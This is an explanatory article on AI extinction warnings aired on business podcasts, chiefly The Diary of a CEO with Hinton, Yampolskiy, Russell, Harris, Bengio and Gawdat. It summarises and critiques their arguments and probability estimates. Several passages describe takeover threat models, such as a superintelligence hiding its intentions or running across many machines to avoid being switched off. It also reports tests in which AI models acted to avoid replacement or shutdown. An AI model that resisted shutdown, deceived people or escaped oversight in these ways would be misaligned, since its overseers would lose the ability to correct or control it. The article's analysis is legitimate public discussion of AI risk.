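# AI extinction warnings on business and self-improvement podcasts

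## Which shows and guests are these?

Since 2023, several popular podcasts about business and self-improvement have run long interviews with scientists and former technology executives who warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could end humanity. The main example is The Diary of a CEO, a British show that the entrepreneur Steven Bartlett hosts and films for YouTube. On 1 June 2023, he released a nearly two-hour interview with Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive, under the title "EMERGENCY EPISODE: Ex-Google Officer Finally Speaks Out On The Dangers Of AI!"

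The notes to The Diary Of CEO's *EMERGENCY EPISODE* (2023) summarize Gawdat's career. He began as a systems engineer at IBM Egypt, moved to NCR in Abu Dhabi, spent seven and a half years at Microsoft and joined Google in 2007 to start its business in emerging markets. In 2013 he went to Google X, the company's innovation arm, where he became chief business officer. He left in 2018 to work on a campaign to make a billion people happier. The topics listed include how AI would have changed the world by 2025, then less than two years away, and his solutions for gaining control of it. The notes also include a link to buy his book *Scary Smart*, subtitled "The Future of Artificial Intelligence and How You Can Save Our World". The word "finally" in the episode's title fits poorly, since Gawdat had left Google five years earlier and had already written a book on the subject.

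Later episodes follow much the same pattern. An industry insider predicts that life will be very different by a certain year, and listeners get something to do about it.

### The kind of show

Bartlett is 34. He dropped out of university, built a social media marketing company and is now an investor on the BBC programme Dragons' Den. On Apple Podcasts, which lists *The Diary Of A CEO with Steven Bartlett* under Business, he says he started out as "a broke, university dropout". The show's blurb on Podurama describes a wider aim. Its guests are "CEOs, experts, therapists, and leaders", and Bartlett hopes that "their lessons will help both you and him live better lives". The show also treats Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who expects the end of the world, as someone with lessons to give. His 2025 interview includes a chapter called "What Should I Do Differently After This Conversation?",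 which comes straight after one on Bitcoin.

Bartlett does not call himself a journalist. "I have conversations with people," he said in the Los Angeles Times' *Steven Bartlett* (2026), adding that he admires journalism but lacks the skills for it. He traced his approach to a prison visit, where a young offender said he could not listen to a recommended episode because the speakers used big words. Bartlett now describes himself as "a bridge" to whichever listener knows least about the topic, so with a technical guest he sees his job as putting the claim into plain words. He says he has to fight his own urge to look intelligent.

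The show began with business stories, not experts. The first episode came out on 29 September 2017, and for five episodes Bartlett talked about his own experience in business. The first guest, the head of a design agency, appeared in the sixth. The Los Angeles Times places the start in the pandemic, more than two years too late. Recently Heard's *How Steven Bartlett Fooled The World*, a hostile article, dates the move to regular interviews to 2019 and quotes titles from the period such as "£100m in Revenue Aged 27" and "From £27 to £72m". Founders' stories like these gave the show its name and its first audience. By December 2024 UnHerd (2024) was describing its "evolution into a much broader media product", with guests such as the former British prime minister Boris Johnson.

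Health advice took up much of the new space, in episodes such as "The Truth About Dairy, Sugar, Fruit And Fasting", and led to the show's first serious trouble over accuracy. The BBC World Service analysed 23 health episodes from 2024 and found potentially harmful claims in 15 of them. Bartlett's team said the BBC had looked at only a small number of episodes and created a misleading picture. Bartlett has since told the Los Angeles Times that the show has employed a full-time medical fact-checker with a PhD for about a year and a half, which would mean the fact-checker started in the spring of 2025, some months after the BBC's findings.

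AI is the third stage. According to the Recently Heard article, many episodes now focus on AI and health. Bartlett still covers other subjects, and in October 2026 he interviewed the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy.

### The guests and their episodes

Gawdat has returned twice to talk about AI, on 4 August 2025 and on 1 June 2026, three years to the day after his first AI episode. Bartlett opens the 2025 episode by recalling their earlier talk about *Scary Smart* and says that AI has since developed at a "tremendous, alarming, mind-boggling rate" (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). Gawdat spent most of his career on the commercial side of technology. He speaks as someone who watched AI develop from inside a large company, and as a writer on happiness.

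Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have a different kind of authority, because they helped to develop the methods behind current AI. Both worked for decades on neural networks, computer systems that learn from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. Hinton won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. According to the notes to The Diary Of CEO's *Godfather of AI* (2025), he left Google in 2023 to warn people about the dangers of the technology. Spoken Goods' *Creator of AI* (2025), an automated summary of Bengio's episode, describes how he continued to believe in neural networks through the 2000s while colleagues doubted them. He then turned down lucrative offers from technology companies, which seemed to him to want the method mainly for manipulative advertising, and stayed at a university in Canada. He began to worry about catastrophe when ChatGPT was released, and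 wondered whether his grandson would have a life in twenty years. He now works on training methods that would make AI safe by design, partly through the organisation LawZero.

Stuart Russell, the guest on The Diary Of A CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. He directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI there, which studies how people can keep control of machines more capable than themselves. The episode's notes also mention his bestseller on that problem, *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*.

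Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has spent his career studying the dangers of AI. The Diary Of A CEO's producers credit him, in the notes to *These Are The Only 5 Jobs That Will Remain In 2030* (2025), with more than a hundred papers on the subject and with coining the term "AI safety" in 2010.

Tristan Harris came to AI from social media. He was a design ethicist at Google, studying how products affect the people who use them, and later co-founded the Center for Humane Technology. Many listeners will have known him from the Netflix film The Social Dilemma, which the producers mention in the notes to The Diary Of CEO's *AI Expert* (2025). He focuses on companies' incentives to capture attention and, now, to race one another to build stronger AI.

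Two guests from the summer of 2026 hold nearly opposite views. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, now forecasts AI's progress and was the lead author of AI 2027, a widely read scenario of how AI might develop. The Diary Of CEO's producers write in the notes to *OpenAI Whistleblower FINALLY Speaks* (2026) that he gave up $2 million rather than stay silent. Ed Zitron runs a public relations firm and the podcast Better Offline. He appears in The Diary Of CEO's *The Man Who Calls BS On AI* (2026) as a critic who thinks the AI industry is a financial bubble.

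Zitron returned three weeks later for a debate with Yampolskiy and two newcomers. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian centre for AI safety, and Andrew McAfee is a principal research scientist at MIT. According to Infobae's *Uno cree que la IA nos va a extinguir* (2026), the debate was prompted by Jacob Coxon's resignation from the AI company Anthropic and his public claim that people who build AI seriously believe it could kill everyone within the decade. Bartlett had hosted an earlier AI debate on The Diary Of A CEO in May 2025, when the software executive Amjad Masad, the biologist Bret Weinstein and the entrepreneur Daniel Priestley argued about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own.

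The dates below come from the show's own notes, except that Bengio's is from Spoken Goods and StationLM's *Creator of AI* (2025), and the September 2026 debate's is from Infobae.

| Date | Guest | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2023 | Mo Gawdat | The dangers of AI and how to gain control of it |
| 12 May 2025 | Amjad Masad, Bret Weinstein, Daniel Priestley | Debate on AI agents |
| 16 June 2025 | Geoffrey Hinton | Deadly threats from AI, with a 20% chance of extinction |
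| 4 August 2025 | Mo Gawdat | Global collapse, lost jobs and a 15-year dystopia |
| 4 September 2025 | Roman Yampolskiy | The end of humanity and the loss of 99% of jobs |
| 27 November 2025 | Tristan Harris | A race to build uncontrollable AI |
| 4 December 2025 | Stuart Russell | The AI race and the failure of governments to regulate it |
| 18 December 2025 | Yoshua Bengio | Catastrophic risks and possible remedies |
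| 1 June 2026 | Mo Gawdat | Lost jobs and the people in charge of AI |
| 13 July 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo | A 70% chance of disaster and a plan to avoid it |
| 27 August 2026 | Ed Zitron | AI as a bubble that could sink the economy |
| 17 September 2026 | Roman Yampolskiy, Nate Soares, Ed Zitron, Andrew McAfee | Debate on whether AI could make humanity extinct |

Seven of these twelve episodes came out between May and December 2025, with Harris, Russell and Bengio all appearing within three weeks. The interviews run from an hour and a half (Hinton, Yampolskiy) to more than two and a half hours (Gawdat's second). AI also comes up with guests who focus on other subjects. In mid-2026 Bartlett talked to John Lennox, an Oxford mathematician and defender of Christianity. Christian Today's *Diary of a CEO's Steven Bartlett and John Lennox discuss AI, faith* reports that Lennox worried about people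 treating machines as conscious and about a "colossal power grab" by those who control AI, which are much weaker claims than a prediction that AI will kill everybody.

### What the words mean

An extinction warning is a public statement that AI could kill all or nearly all people. Many frightening claims about AI don't meet this definition. For example, the full title of The Diary Of CEO's *The Next 15 Years Will Be Hell Before We Get To Heaven* (2025) predicts that five jobs will survive and that heaven will follow hell, which implies that people will still be alive. Hinton's and Yampolskiy's descriptions, however, explicitly mention the end of humanity.

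Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most mental work as well as people, though speakers define it differently. After Gawdat's second episode, Fortune (2025) reported that he expects AGI to be better than most humans at everything, which is a stricter test and appears to include physical work. Yet ten months later, the description of The Diary Of CEO's *Tech Whistleblower* (2026) said he would reveal "why AGI has already arrived". Taken literally, the two claims imply that AI overtook most people at everything in the meantime. Bengio is wary of any single threshold. According to Spoken Goods, he told Bartlett that the intelligence of current systems is "jagged", since they can master 200 languages but can't plan effectively more than an hour ahead. On that view, it may be hard to say when AGI has arrived, and a system might become dangerous in one respect while it is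 still poor in another.

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms even the best humans at every mental task, whereas definitions of AGI usually compare the machine with an ordinary person. Yampolskiy fears *general* superintelligence. In the September 2026 debate, he proposed banning it but keeping systems that beat every human at only one job.

An extinction probability is a speaker's estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity. People in the field often call it p(doom). It is usually a personal judgement with no calculation behind it, which helps to explain why the four debaters' answers ranged from zero to "a guarantee" when Bartlett asked for their numbers. According to Infobae, Yampolskiy's guarantee is conditional on someone building a general superintelligence. A person could accept it and still put the overall chance of extinction low because they think nobody will manage to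 build one.

Numbers like these easily change meaning as they move from a conversation into a headline. The title of Kokotajlo's episode gives AI a 70% chance "Of Going Horribly Wrong". The description opens by giving the same figure as the chance that AI "leads to human extinction", and further down he puts the odds of "catastrophe" as high as 70%. These are three different claims, because AI could go horribly wrong or cause a catastrophe without killing everyone, and in the last claim 70% is an upper limit.

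The remaining two terms describe different ways harm could come about. Misuse risk is harm done by people who use AI as a tool, for instance to design a virus or break into a bank's computers. Loss of control is harm done by AI systems that act against what people want and that nobody can stop. Hinton made this distinction on Bartlett's show. Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* quotes him as saying that misuse accounts for "most of the risks and all of the short-term risks", and that there are also risks "that come from AI getting super smart and understanding it doesn't need us".

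The chapter list of his episode has roughly those proportions. Chapters on cyber-attacks, viruses, corrupt elections, echo chambers and autonomous weapons, with some discussion of regulation, take up most of the time from about the twelfth minute to the thirtieth. The chapter on keeping AI from taking over lasts under two minutes, though a longer one on superintelligence comes later. Headings are a rough guide, since a speaker can return to a subject anywhere. Still, a listener who came to hear about the 20% chance of extinction would have spent a good deal of the episode hearing about what criminals and governments might do with AI.

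Gawdat has also come to focus on people. According to the description of his 2026 episode, the people in charge of AI are the greatest danger, ahead of the technology itself.

### Other shows

In 2023 Bankless, a podcast about cryptocurrency and finance, gave a blunter warning than The Diary of a CEO in an episode titled "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky". *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* (Shapira, 2026) cites the episode. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, founded the institute that Soares now leads.

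Harris is the best guest for comparing shows, because he took his case to three business podcasts. The first was How I Built This, on which Guy Raz usually interviews founders about how they started their companies. Its offshoot, How I Built This Lab, released the first of two episodes with Harris on 22 February 2024. The notes to How I Built This' *The peril (and promise) of AI with Tristan Harris* (2024) pair his claim that AI could pose an "existential threat to the entire world" with the question of how to make sure that people use it for good. The show has roots in public radio, and the notes also credit a producer who researched the episode, an editor and an audio engineer.

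Harris's interview with Bartlett followed on 27 November 2025. According to the episode description, ChatGPT, China and Elon Musk are racing to build uncontrollable AI that will blackmail humans and hack democracy, and AI will take 99% of jobs by 2030. Listeners who shared the episode through a special link could earn points towards prizes.

Two weeks later, on 11 December, Harris appeared on The Prof G Pod, hosted by the business professor Scott Galloway. The notes to the episode, *The AI Dilemma* (2025), focus on children, covering AI companions and teenagers' mental health before turning to the coming shock to jobs. They also discuss the race between the United States and China towards AGI, but the feared outcome is a concentration of power, and they do not mention extinction. Harris's remedies are age limits, liability laws and a "global reset".

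The conversations overlapped more than their descriptions do. Bartlett's episode also has chapters on AI companions and a teenager's death, though they come more than an hour and twenty minutes in. The shows led with different subjects. Raz's began with a danger that people might still turn to good use, Galloway's with a harm to children that the law could limit, and Bartlett's with a collapse by 2027.

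By autumn 2026 the question had spread to shows unrelated to business. On 18 September, the day after Bartlett's four-way debate, the American radio host Bobby Bones released *Is AI Really Going to Kill Us All?* (2026), an episode of The Bobby Bones Show, which its distributor lists under entertainment news. His guest, Dan Neely, came on to explain why some experts see a real risk to humanity and how worried listeners should be.

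## Why do the guests say AI could end humanity?

Most of the guests make a similar argument. They say that machines will become more intelligent than people, that nobody knows how to make sure the machines' goals match people's, and that the companies building them won't wait until someone does. Few guests give every part of this argument equal attention. Hinton talks most about how machines might overtake us, Russell about their goals, Yampolskiy about control, and Harris about the race between companies. Gawdat accepts much of the argument but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion.

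### How machines could overtake people

Hinton told Bartlett on The Diary Of A CEO that he came late to this worry. Other people had seen the danger twenty years earlier, but neural networks were then so bad at vision and speech that the idea seemed silly to him. He changed his mind towards the end of his decade at Google. He was trying to run language models on analog hardware, which would use much less energy, and noticed how much better digital computers are at sharing what they learn. Around the same time, ChatGPT came out and Google's PaLM system explained why a joke was funny, which Hinton had long treated as a milestone for real understanding.

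His argument about sharing starts from how a neural network stores knowledge, which is in the strengths, or weights, of the connections between many simple units. The network learns by changing these weights slightly, so that one unit gives another, for example, 2.5 "votes" for switching on instead of 2.4. Because the network is digital, two computers can run exact copies of it. Each copy can read a different part of the internet, and averaging their weights lets both gain from what either has read.

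People can't share knowledge by copying connection strengths, because every brain is wired differently. The connection strengths in Bartlett's head would be useless to Hinton, so they have to talk. Hinton estimates that a sentence carries perhaps 100 bits and that people transfer around 10 bits a second, while the machines exchange trillions of bits a second. The machines also outlive their hardware, since anyone who has saved the weights can run them on a new computer, whereas a person's knowledge dies with the person.

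Hinton also thinks that machines will be more creative than people. He says a model like GPT-4 holds thousands of times more knowledge than any person, in about a hundredth as many connections as a brain has. To fit it all in, the model has to find what different things have in common. He once asked GPT-4, when it couldn't search the web, why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. It replied that both are chain reactions, on very different scales of time and energy. Bartlett didn't know the answer, and Hinton said most people wouldn't.

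The sharing argument explains well how chatbots came to know more facts than anyone alive, but it is a weaker reason to expect machines that plan and invent far better than people. Copies of a model that read different parts of the internet are still reading what people wrote, and Hinton concedes that training on human data might keep AI from becoming much smarter than humans. The comparison of bit rates also exaggerates the gap, because averaging a trillion weights does not transfer a trillion new facts, and a short sentence can teach a person a lot when the listener already knows so much. Hinton is uncertain about the timing himself. He guesses that superintelligence will arrive in ten to twenty years, but he told Bartlett that it might take fifty.

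His next argument doesn't depend on when superintelligence arrives. If a superintelligence wanted to get rid of people, he says, nobody could stop it, so the only protection is to make sure it never wants to. He says anyone who wants to know what life is like for a species that isn't the most intelligent should "ask a chicken". He mentions one method it could use, a contagious, lethal and slow-acting virus that everybody would catch before anyone noticed, but he thinks there are too many possibilities to be worth listing.

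Hinton could name only one case where the less intelligent party stays in charge, a baby and its mother. Evolution made the baby's crying unbearable to her. He also compared AI to a tiger cub, which is cuddly now but will be able to kill its owner in seconds once grown. Bartlett pointed out that lions are sometimes affectionate towards the people who raise them. Hinton agreed, and said we don't know whether we can make AI that won't want to hurt us.

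The tiger comparison conveys the stakes well but doesn't show how likely the danger is. As Hinton himself said, a tiger has a lot of innate behaviour, which is why we know it won't be safe when it grows up. Nobody knows what innate behaviour a superintelligence will have. His argument so far is that we can't rule out a superintelligence turning on us, and that we would lose if it did. Listeners had to look to other guests for a reason to expect that it would turn on us.

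### Where dangerous goals would come from

AI safety researchers usually answer that a machine could threaten humanity without hating anyone. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and controls more resources, so a capable machine might resist people because they are in its way. The researchers call this instrumental convergence. In *Human Compatible*, Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch the coffee, which it can't do if someone switches it off.

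In his interview with Bartlett, Russell explained the problem with the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and lost his food, his water and his daughter. According to *Playing Russian Roulette With Humanity*, esguniversity's newsletter summary of the conversation, Russell argued that people are no better than Midas at saying what they want. Human values are messy and often contradictory, and people disagree about what the best future would be. A powerful machine that took our instructions literally could therefore do terrible damage by obeying them.

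The Midas argument is weaker now because today's chatbots learn from enormous amounts of human writing and are fairly good at working out what people mean but don't say. Most would infer that Midas wanted to keep his daughter. This objection doesn't affect Russell's second argument, which is that current systems aren't given explicit goals. Developers grow them, in the summary's phrase, by adjusting trillions of settings until they behave as intended. Russell compares such a system to a chain-link fence the size of the San Francisco Bay Area, in complete darkness, with signals passing through its adjustable links. Engineers know how to tune the fence but not what is going on inside. A system like that could understand exactly what people want and still pursue something else.

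Researchers can now read some of what happens inside these networks, but nobody can take a large model and list its goals. This is a better worry than the Midas one, but less specific. Not knowing a system's goals is a good reason to test it and keep it away from anything vital, but that doesn't mean the goals are lethal.

To fill that gap, Russell, Harris and Bengio all mention tests in which AI models acted to avoid being replaced or shut down, though how well those tests support the guests' claims is a separate question. Bengio's explanation of the behaviour differs from the coffee robot example, in which any goal gives a machine a reason to survive. In his interview he suggested that models pick up the wish to survive by imitating text that people wrote. If any goal leads machines to resist shutdown, better training data won't fix the problem, but if they are copying human characters,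 a different way of training might. Bengio is betting on the second explanation with his work at LawZero.

Russell also raised what he calls the gorilla problem, the first topic listed in the producers' notes to his episode of The Diary Of A CEO. The ancestors of gorillas unintentionally gave rise to the line that led to humans, who became more intelligent, and the survival of gorillas now depends on what humans decide. The comparison illustrates loss of control clearly, but gorillas still exist, in reduced numbers, partly because some humans care about them. People could also lose control of their future without dying out, and several guests slip from talking about loss of control to talking about extinction.

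### Whether anyone could stay in control

Hinton told Bartlett that the search for safe superintelligence "might be hopeless" but might also succeed. In his September 2025 interview, Yampolskiy said he once believed safe AI was possible but changed his mind because every part of the problem he looked at closely broke up into further problems, like a fractal. He also said that AI's abilities are growing much faster than methods for controlling it. He doesn't think people could switch off a superintelligence, because it could run on many machines at once, like a computer virus or the Bitcoin network, and would anticipate the attempt.

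The "guarantee" of extinction that he offered in the September 2026 debate depends on several further assumptions. One is that the yearly risk stays constant. If a superintelligence had a 1% chance of a fatal failure each year, humanity's chance of surviving n years would be 0.99^n, which is about 37% after a century and less than 1% after five centuries. On this reasoning, any constant risk eventually ends in disaster. But if the yearly risk started at 1% and halved every decade, because people or the machines themselves kept improving the safeguards, humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely would be about four in five.

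Yampolskiy also has to assume that the first serious failure would be the last one. Most technologies fail in small ways before they fail in large ones, and engineers learn from the small failures. He can reply that a superintelligence would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning. That reply works for a machine far ahead of everybody, but less well for one that is slightly ahead while thousands of people and other AI systems watch it.

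Yampolskiy's academic work draws on a result from computer science that no general procedure can predict the behaviour of every possible program. The result is sound, but engineers only need to build one program they can trust, just as they can build a safe bridge without proving that all bridges will stand. Yampolskiy can fairly say that no one has shown how to do this for a system more intelligent than its makers. He would put the burden of proof on the companies, which is much easier to defend than the claim that controlling such a system is impossible. Even his guarantee applies only if somebody builds such a machine, and he wants a ban on building it.

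### Why the companies don't stop

Bartlett objected that people were also terrified of the atomic bomb, and we're still here. Hinton replied that the bomb was only good for one thing, while AI will be useful in healthcare, education and almost any industry with data. He said that nobody will stop developing something so useful, and that countries that sell weapons want it for battle robots. He also noted that the European Union's rules on AI exempt military uses.

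Hinton explains well why AI is harder to stop than the bomb, but Bartlett had asked why the fear of AI should come true when the fear of the bomb didn't. Hinton could have given his real reason for thinking the cases differ, which is that a bomb never decides anything for itself.

Harris made the fullest case that the race itself is the danger, in The Diary Of CEO's *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!* (2025). He says companies think they are racing to build a machine that could do any mental work. An advance in rocketry doesn't help biology, but such a machine would speed up all science and technology, because they all come from thinking. Unlike nuclear weapons, it could also help invent better versions of itself, since a company with an automated AI researcher could run a hundred million copies of it. The people in charge therefore believe that whoever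 builds it first will own the world economy and have a decisive military advantage.

To a company that believes it must win the AI race, lost jobs, higher energy prices and security risks look small next to coming second. Each company also believes that its rivals are less responsible than it is, so slowing down seems wrong as well as bad for its competitive position. Harris thinks this competition leads decent people to take shortcuts. He told Bartlett that the heads of the companies do care about humanity on some level.

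Harris added that the normal fear of disaster may not restrain AI leaders. Everybody loses a nuclear war, and that helped the superpowers negotiate. But Harris thinks some AI leaders see extinction differently, because even in the worst case they would have built humanity's successor. As evidence, he repeated a story he had heard about a co-founder of one of the leading AI companies. Given a hypothetical 20% chance that everyone dies and an 80% chance of utopia, the man said he would clearly go ahead.

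Harris heard this story second-hand. Bartlett replied that he had heard almost the same words from a successful friend, who was describing a talk with the founder of "maybe the biggest AI company in the world". Neither of them named anybody. They may have been describing the same conversation, in which case Bartlett's version doesn't confirm Harris's. The 20% was part of the question put to the co-founder, so the story doesn't show that he thinks the risk is that high.

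Harris's argument about incentives is stronger, but incentives alone don't lead to extinction. Airlines compete fiercely and still fly safely, because a crash is bad for business and regulators are watching. A race in AI is deadly only if the product can escape control, and to show that it can, Harris relies on the kind of argument that Hinton and Yampolskiy make. He seems to know this, since he told Bartlett's audience that they needn't accept the "sci-fi level risks" to be very concerned. Of the six guests' warnings, his depends least on extinction.

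The usual argument against slowing down AI is that China will build it anyway. Harris answered that people accept that the technology is uncontrollable, then worry that China will get a controllable version. If nobody can control it, he argued, China gains nothing by finishing first, and the Chinese Communist Party cares about control more than anything. He takes this as grounds for the leading powers to agree on limits. But governments may not believe that the technology will stay uncontrollable. Each could expect its own engineers to solve the problem first, or think that a system it can mostly control is worth the risk, and so keep racing for the reasons Harris describes.

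Harris pointed to the Montreal Protocol as proof that an agreement is possible. Under it, 195 countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Bartlett countered with global warming, where decades of public education have not overcome the economic incentives. Bartlett's comparison is probably closer, because by Harris's own account governments replaced the harmful chemicals with others that did the same job. The closest substitute for AGI is Yampolskiy's proposal to build systems that each excel at one task, and those wouldn't satisfy anyone who hopes to own the world economy.

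esguniversity reports that Russell cited an estimate of $15 quadrillion for the economic value of AGI, a prize large enough to attract governments and investors whatever the consequences. He compared AGI developers to nuclear engineers who have no real answer when asked how they will prevent an explosion. Any society would close that plant at once. The comparison works as an argument that developers should have to show AGI is safe. A nuclear engineer can estimate the chance of a meltdown from known physics and the failure rates of pumps and valves, and a regulator can check the calculation. Nobody can do the same for AGI. Russell takes that as a reason not to switch it on, and it is a good reason, but the missing calculation isn't evidence that the risk is high.

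Hinton and Harris disagree about whether the AI race can be slowed. Hinton doesn't believe it will be, because countries and companies are competing and, in his words, "if the US slowed it down, China wouldn't". He hopes research can make AI safe, and wants governments to force companies to pay for it. Harris sees that resignation as part of the problem. He says that when everyone who builds or funds AI thinks the race is inevitable, their belief helps make it so.

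### Gawdat's other enemy

At the start of The Diary Of CEO's *Ex-Google Officer Finally Speaks Out On The Dangers Of AI!*, Gawdat called AI the most existential challenge humanity would ever face and predicted that machines would be a billion times smarter than us by 2045. He said nobody would stop them because nobody trusts the other side to stop developing AI.

Yet he put the chance of killer robots hunting people in the streets at zero. He then described two other ways AI might kill people without human orders. It might remove oxygen from the air because oxygen rusts its circuits, and people would die as insects do when farmers spray a field. Or it might clear out the inhabitants of New York City like pests to make room for data centres. His estimate for both was "zero percent, at least not in the next 50, 60, 100 years".

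He is so confident because he expects people to do the harm first. He thinks whoever builds killer robots will give them orders before the robots have ideas of their own. A country that learns its enemy has handed its nuclear weapons to a machine might immediately start a war. "We will kill ourselves," he said. His estimate of zero therefore covers only the risk of machines turning on us, not the risk of people using machines to kill. It also doesn't quite follow from his reasons, because a terrible war fought with AI could leave survivors, who would then face the superior machines he expects by 2045.

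His most unusual prediction is that those machines will be kind. He said that people would protect a village from a tiger by killing the tiger, whereas life itself would make more gazelles on the far side of the village. He thinks that more intelligent people tend to care more about other species, and that a far more intelligent machine would see no need to destroy anything, though it might restrict how people live. Bartlett wasn't convinced, and suggested that a machine that learned about global warming might logically decide to deal with the humans causing it. Gawdat replied that the cause would then be humans being annoying, which doesn't really answer the objection.

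Gawdat had also undermined his own reasoning a moment earlier by admitting that some intelligent people don't care about others, which he put down to their values and not their intelligence. If he is right, we can't predict what a machine will value from a billionfold increase in its intelligence. He had even quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as saying that we have no way to make sure a machine has our best interest in mind.

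His remedy was for people to become good parents to AI. He compared it to Superman, who grew up to protect people because the Kents raised him that way, and he believes AI will learn its ethics from how we treat it and one another. If 1% of people set a good example, he reckoned, the machines would learn to disobey the bad parents. But users have much less influence than this suggests, because the companies choose the training data and decide which behaviour to reward, and he thinks those companies are in an arms race.

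When pressed to bet on the future, Gawdat said that by 2037 we might be hiding from what people were doing with the machines, but that things would improve in the 2040s. He ended hopefully, saying we would all be fine "when humans stop hurting humans, because the machines are in charge".

In August 2025 he put a timetable on this hope, predicting about fifteen years of dystopia before something better. He blamed the dystopia on human values in an age of powerful machines, and looked forward to AI taking over from the people at the top. By then his argument depended less on raising the machines well than on removing bad leaders. To judge the latest of the three interviews by its description, he has never blamed the machines, but he has narrowed the blame from humanity in general to the few people who run AI.

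### Six guests, one alarm

The guests agree that AI is moving too fast and that governments should do much more about it, but they differ on most other matters, sometimes completely. Harris told Bartlett that Hinton and Yampolskiy were "saying the same thing" about the race, and a regular listener could easily think this of all the guests' warnings.

| Guest | What goes wrong | Can people keep control? | Chance of extinction |
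|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | A superintelligence comes to want us gone | Unknown, so do the research | 10 to 20% |
| Yampolskiy | Somebody builds a general superintelligence | No | Near certain if somebody builds it |
| Russell | Machines pursue goals that nobody chose or could state | Yes, with a different design | Cites others' 25 to 30% |
| Harris | A race rewards companies for cutting corners | Yes, if the leading powers agree on limits | Gives none |
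| Bengio | Companies race ahead with systems that already misbehave | Possibly, with new training methods | Says even 1% is too high |
| Gawdat | People use AI against one another | Better if the machines take charge | 0% from machines for 50 to 100 years (2023) |

The guests disagree most sharply about what would happen if machines took charge. Yampolskiy and Hinton think that would be the catastrophe itself, or at least the point after which nobody could prevent one. Gawdat, who appeared on the same show as Yampolskiy a month apart, sees it as the way to a good outcome.

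Yampolskiy and Hinton also disagree about what to do. If Yampolskiy is right that superintelligence can never be controlled, money spent on making it safe is wasted, and may do harm by persuading people that it's all right to continue. Hinton thinks no one will stop developing AI, and if so, a ban is unrealistic and safety research is the best hope left. Russell and Bengio are closer to Hinton, since both have spent years on designs for safer machines. In *Human Compatible*, Russell proposes machines that start out unsure of what people want, which gives them a reason to ask and to let people switch them off.

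### What the percentages are worth

"I often say 10 to 20% chance they'll wipe us out," Hinton said of AI systems on The Diary Of A CEO, telling Bartlett that the estimate was "just gut". It falls between two positions he finds extreme. Some people put the risk below 1%, he said, and he mentioned his friend Yann LeCun, a fellow pioneer of neural networks, who thinks humans will always be in control because we'll build obedient machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, on the other hand, is confident that superintelligence would wipe everyone out.

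Nearly every possible number lies between LeCun's estimate and Yudkowsky's. Hinton's only stated reason for choosing a fairly low one is that people are still the ones making AI and are ingenious enough to find a solution if they try, so his estimate is partly a prediction about how hard we'll try. Later in the interview he said that if we don't work out how to build AI that doesn't want to take over, "it's going to take over". He also said that when he feels slightly depressed he thinks people are toast, and when he's cheerful he thinks we'll find a way. The show's description of the episode gave only his upper figure, 20%.

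The other guests' numbers also need careful interpretation. Russell used other people's figures to show that the leaders of the AI race admit the danger. Bengio argues from precaution, so he doesn't need an accurate estimate. In 2023 he told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the chance of a catastrophic outcome, which may or may not include extinction, was around 20%.

Typical answers were lower in the largest survey of researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which includes a future in which people survive without any power. The median answer was 5%, or 10% when the question specifically mentioned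 people's inability to control advanced AI. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave outcomes as bad as extinction at least a 10% chance. Hinton is gloomier than the typical researcher, but a large minority would agree with him.

Forecasters with a record of accuracy are much less worried. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 for specialists in various dangers and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on questions about politics and economics. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as a population below 5,000. The median specialist said 3% and the median superforecaster 0.38%. Hinton's range is roughly 25 to 50 times the superforecasters' figure. The two groups argued for months, with prizes for good arguments,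 but hardly changed each other's minds.

The superforecasters have a record, but they earned it on questions that came up often and had answers within a year or two, and nobody has a record on human extinction. They also made their estimates before ChatGPT came out. The specialists have a different weakness, because people who think AI is likely to be deadly are more likely to make a career of studying it.

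Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction can't be checked the way weather forecasts can. If it rains on about a fifth of the days when a forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain, her 20% forecasts are accurate. Extinction can happen only once, so there are no similar cases to count. Hinton made a similar point when he said that we have never had to deal with things smarter than ourselves and don't know how to estimate the probabilities.

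A score for a single forecast doesn't help much either. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the square of the gap between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If humanity survives, someone who gave extinction a 20% chance scores 0.04, and someone who gave it 1% scores 0.0001. If humanity doesn't survive, nobody will be left to calculate the scores, so any recorded result will favour the optimist, whoever had the better reasons. Scoring also requires a deadline, as in the tournament. Hinton gave Bartlett no date with his figure, so humanity's survival to 2100 wouldn't prove him wrong.

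## How do the episodes set their emotional tone?

Before viewers hear any argument on YouTube, they see an episode's thumbnail, title and description, then a montage of clips and often a few words from Bartlett. The guests make the arguments, but Bartlett's team creates the thumbnail, title and description and edits the montage, so an episode can sound much more frightening than its guest.

### Thumbnail, title and description

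A thumbnail has room for a face and a few words, which favours the bluntest version of a claim. When Bartlett interviewed the American vice president, JD Vance, in June 2026, his team titled the episode "No One Saw This Coming, The Ceasefire Is Real!" and put a bigger claim, "The Iran War Is Over", on the cover image. As Recently Heard points out, the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz continued.

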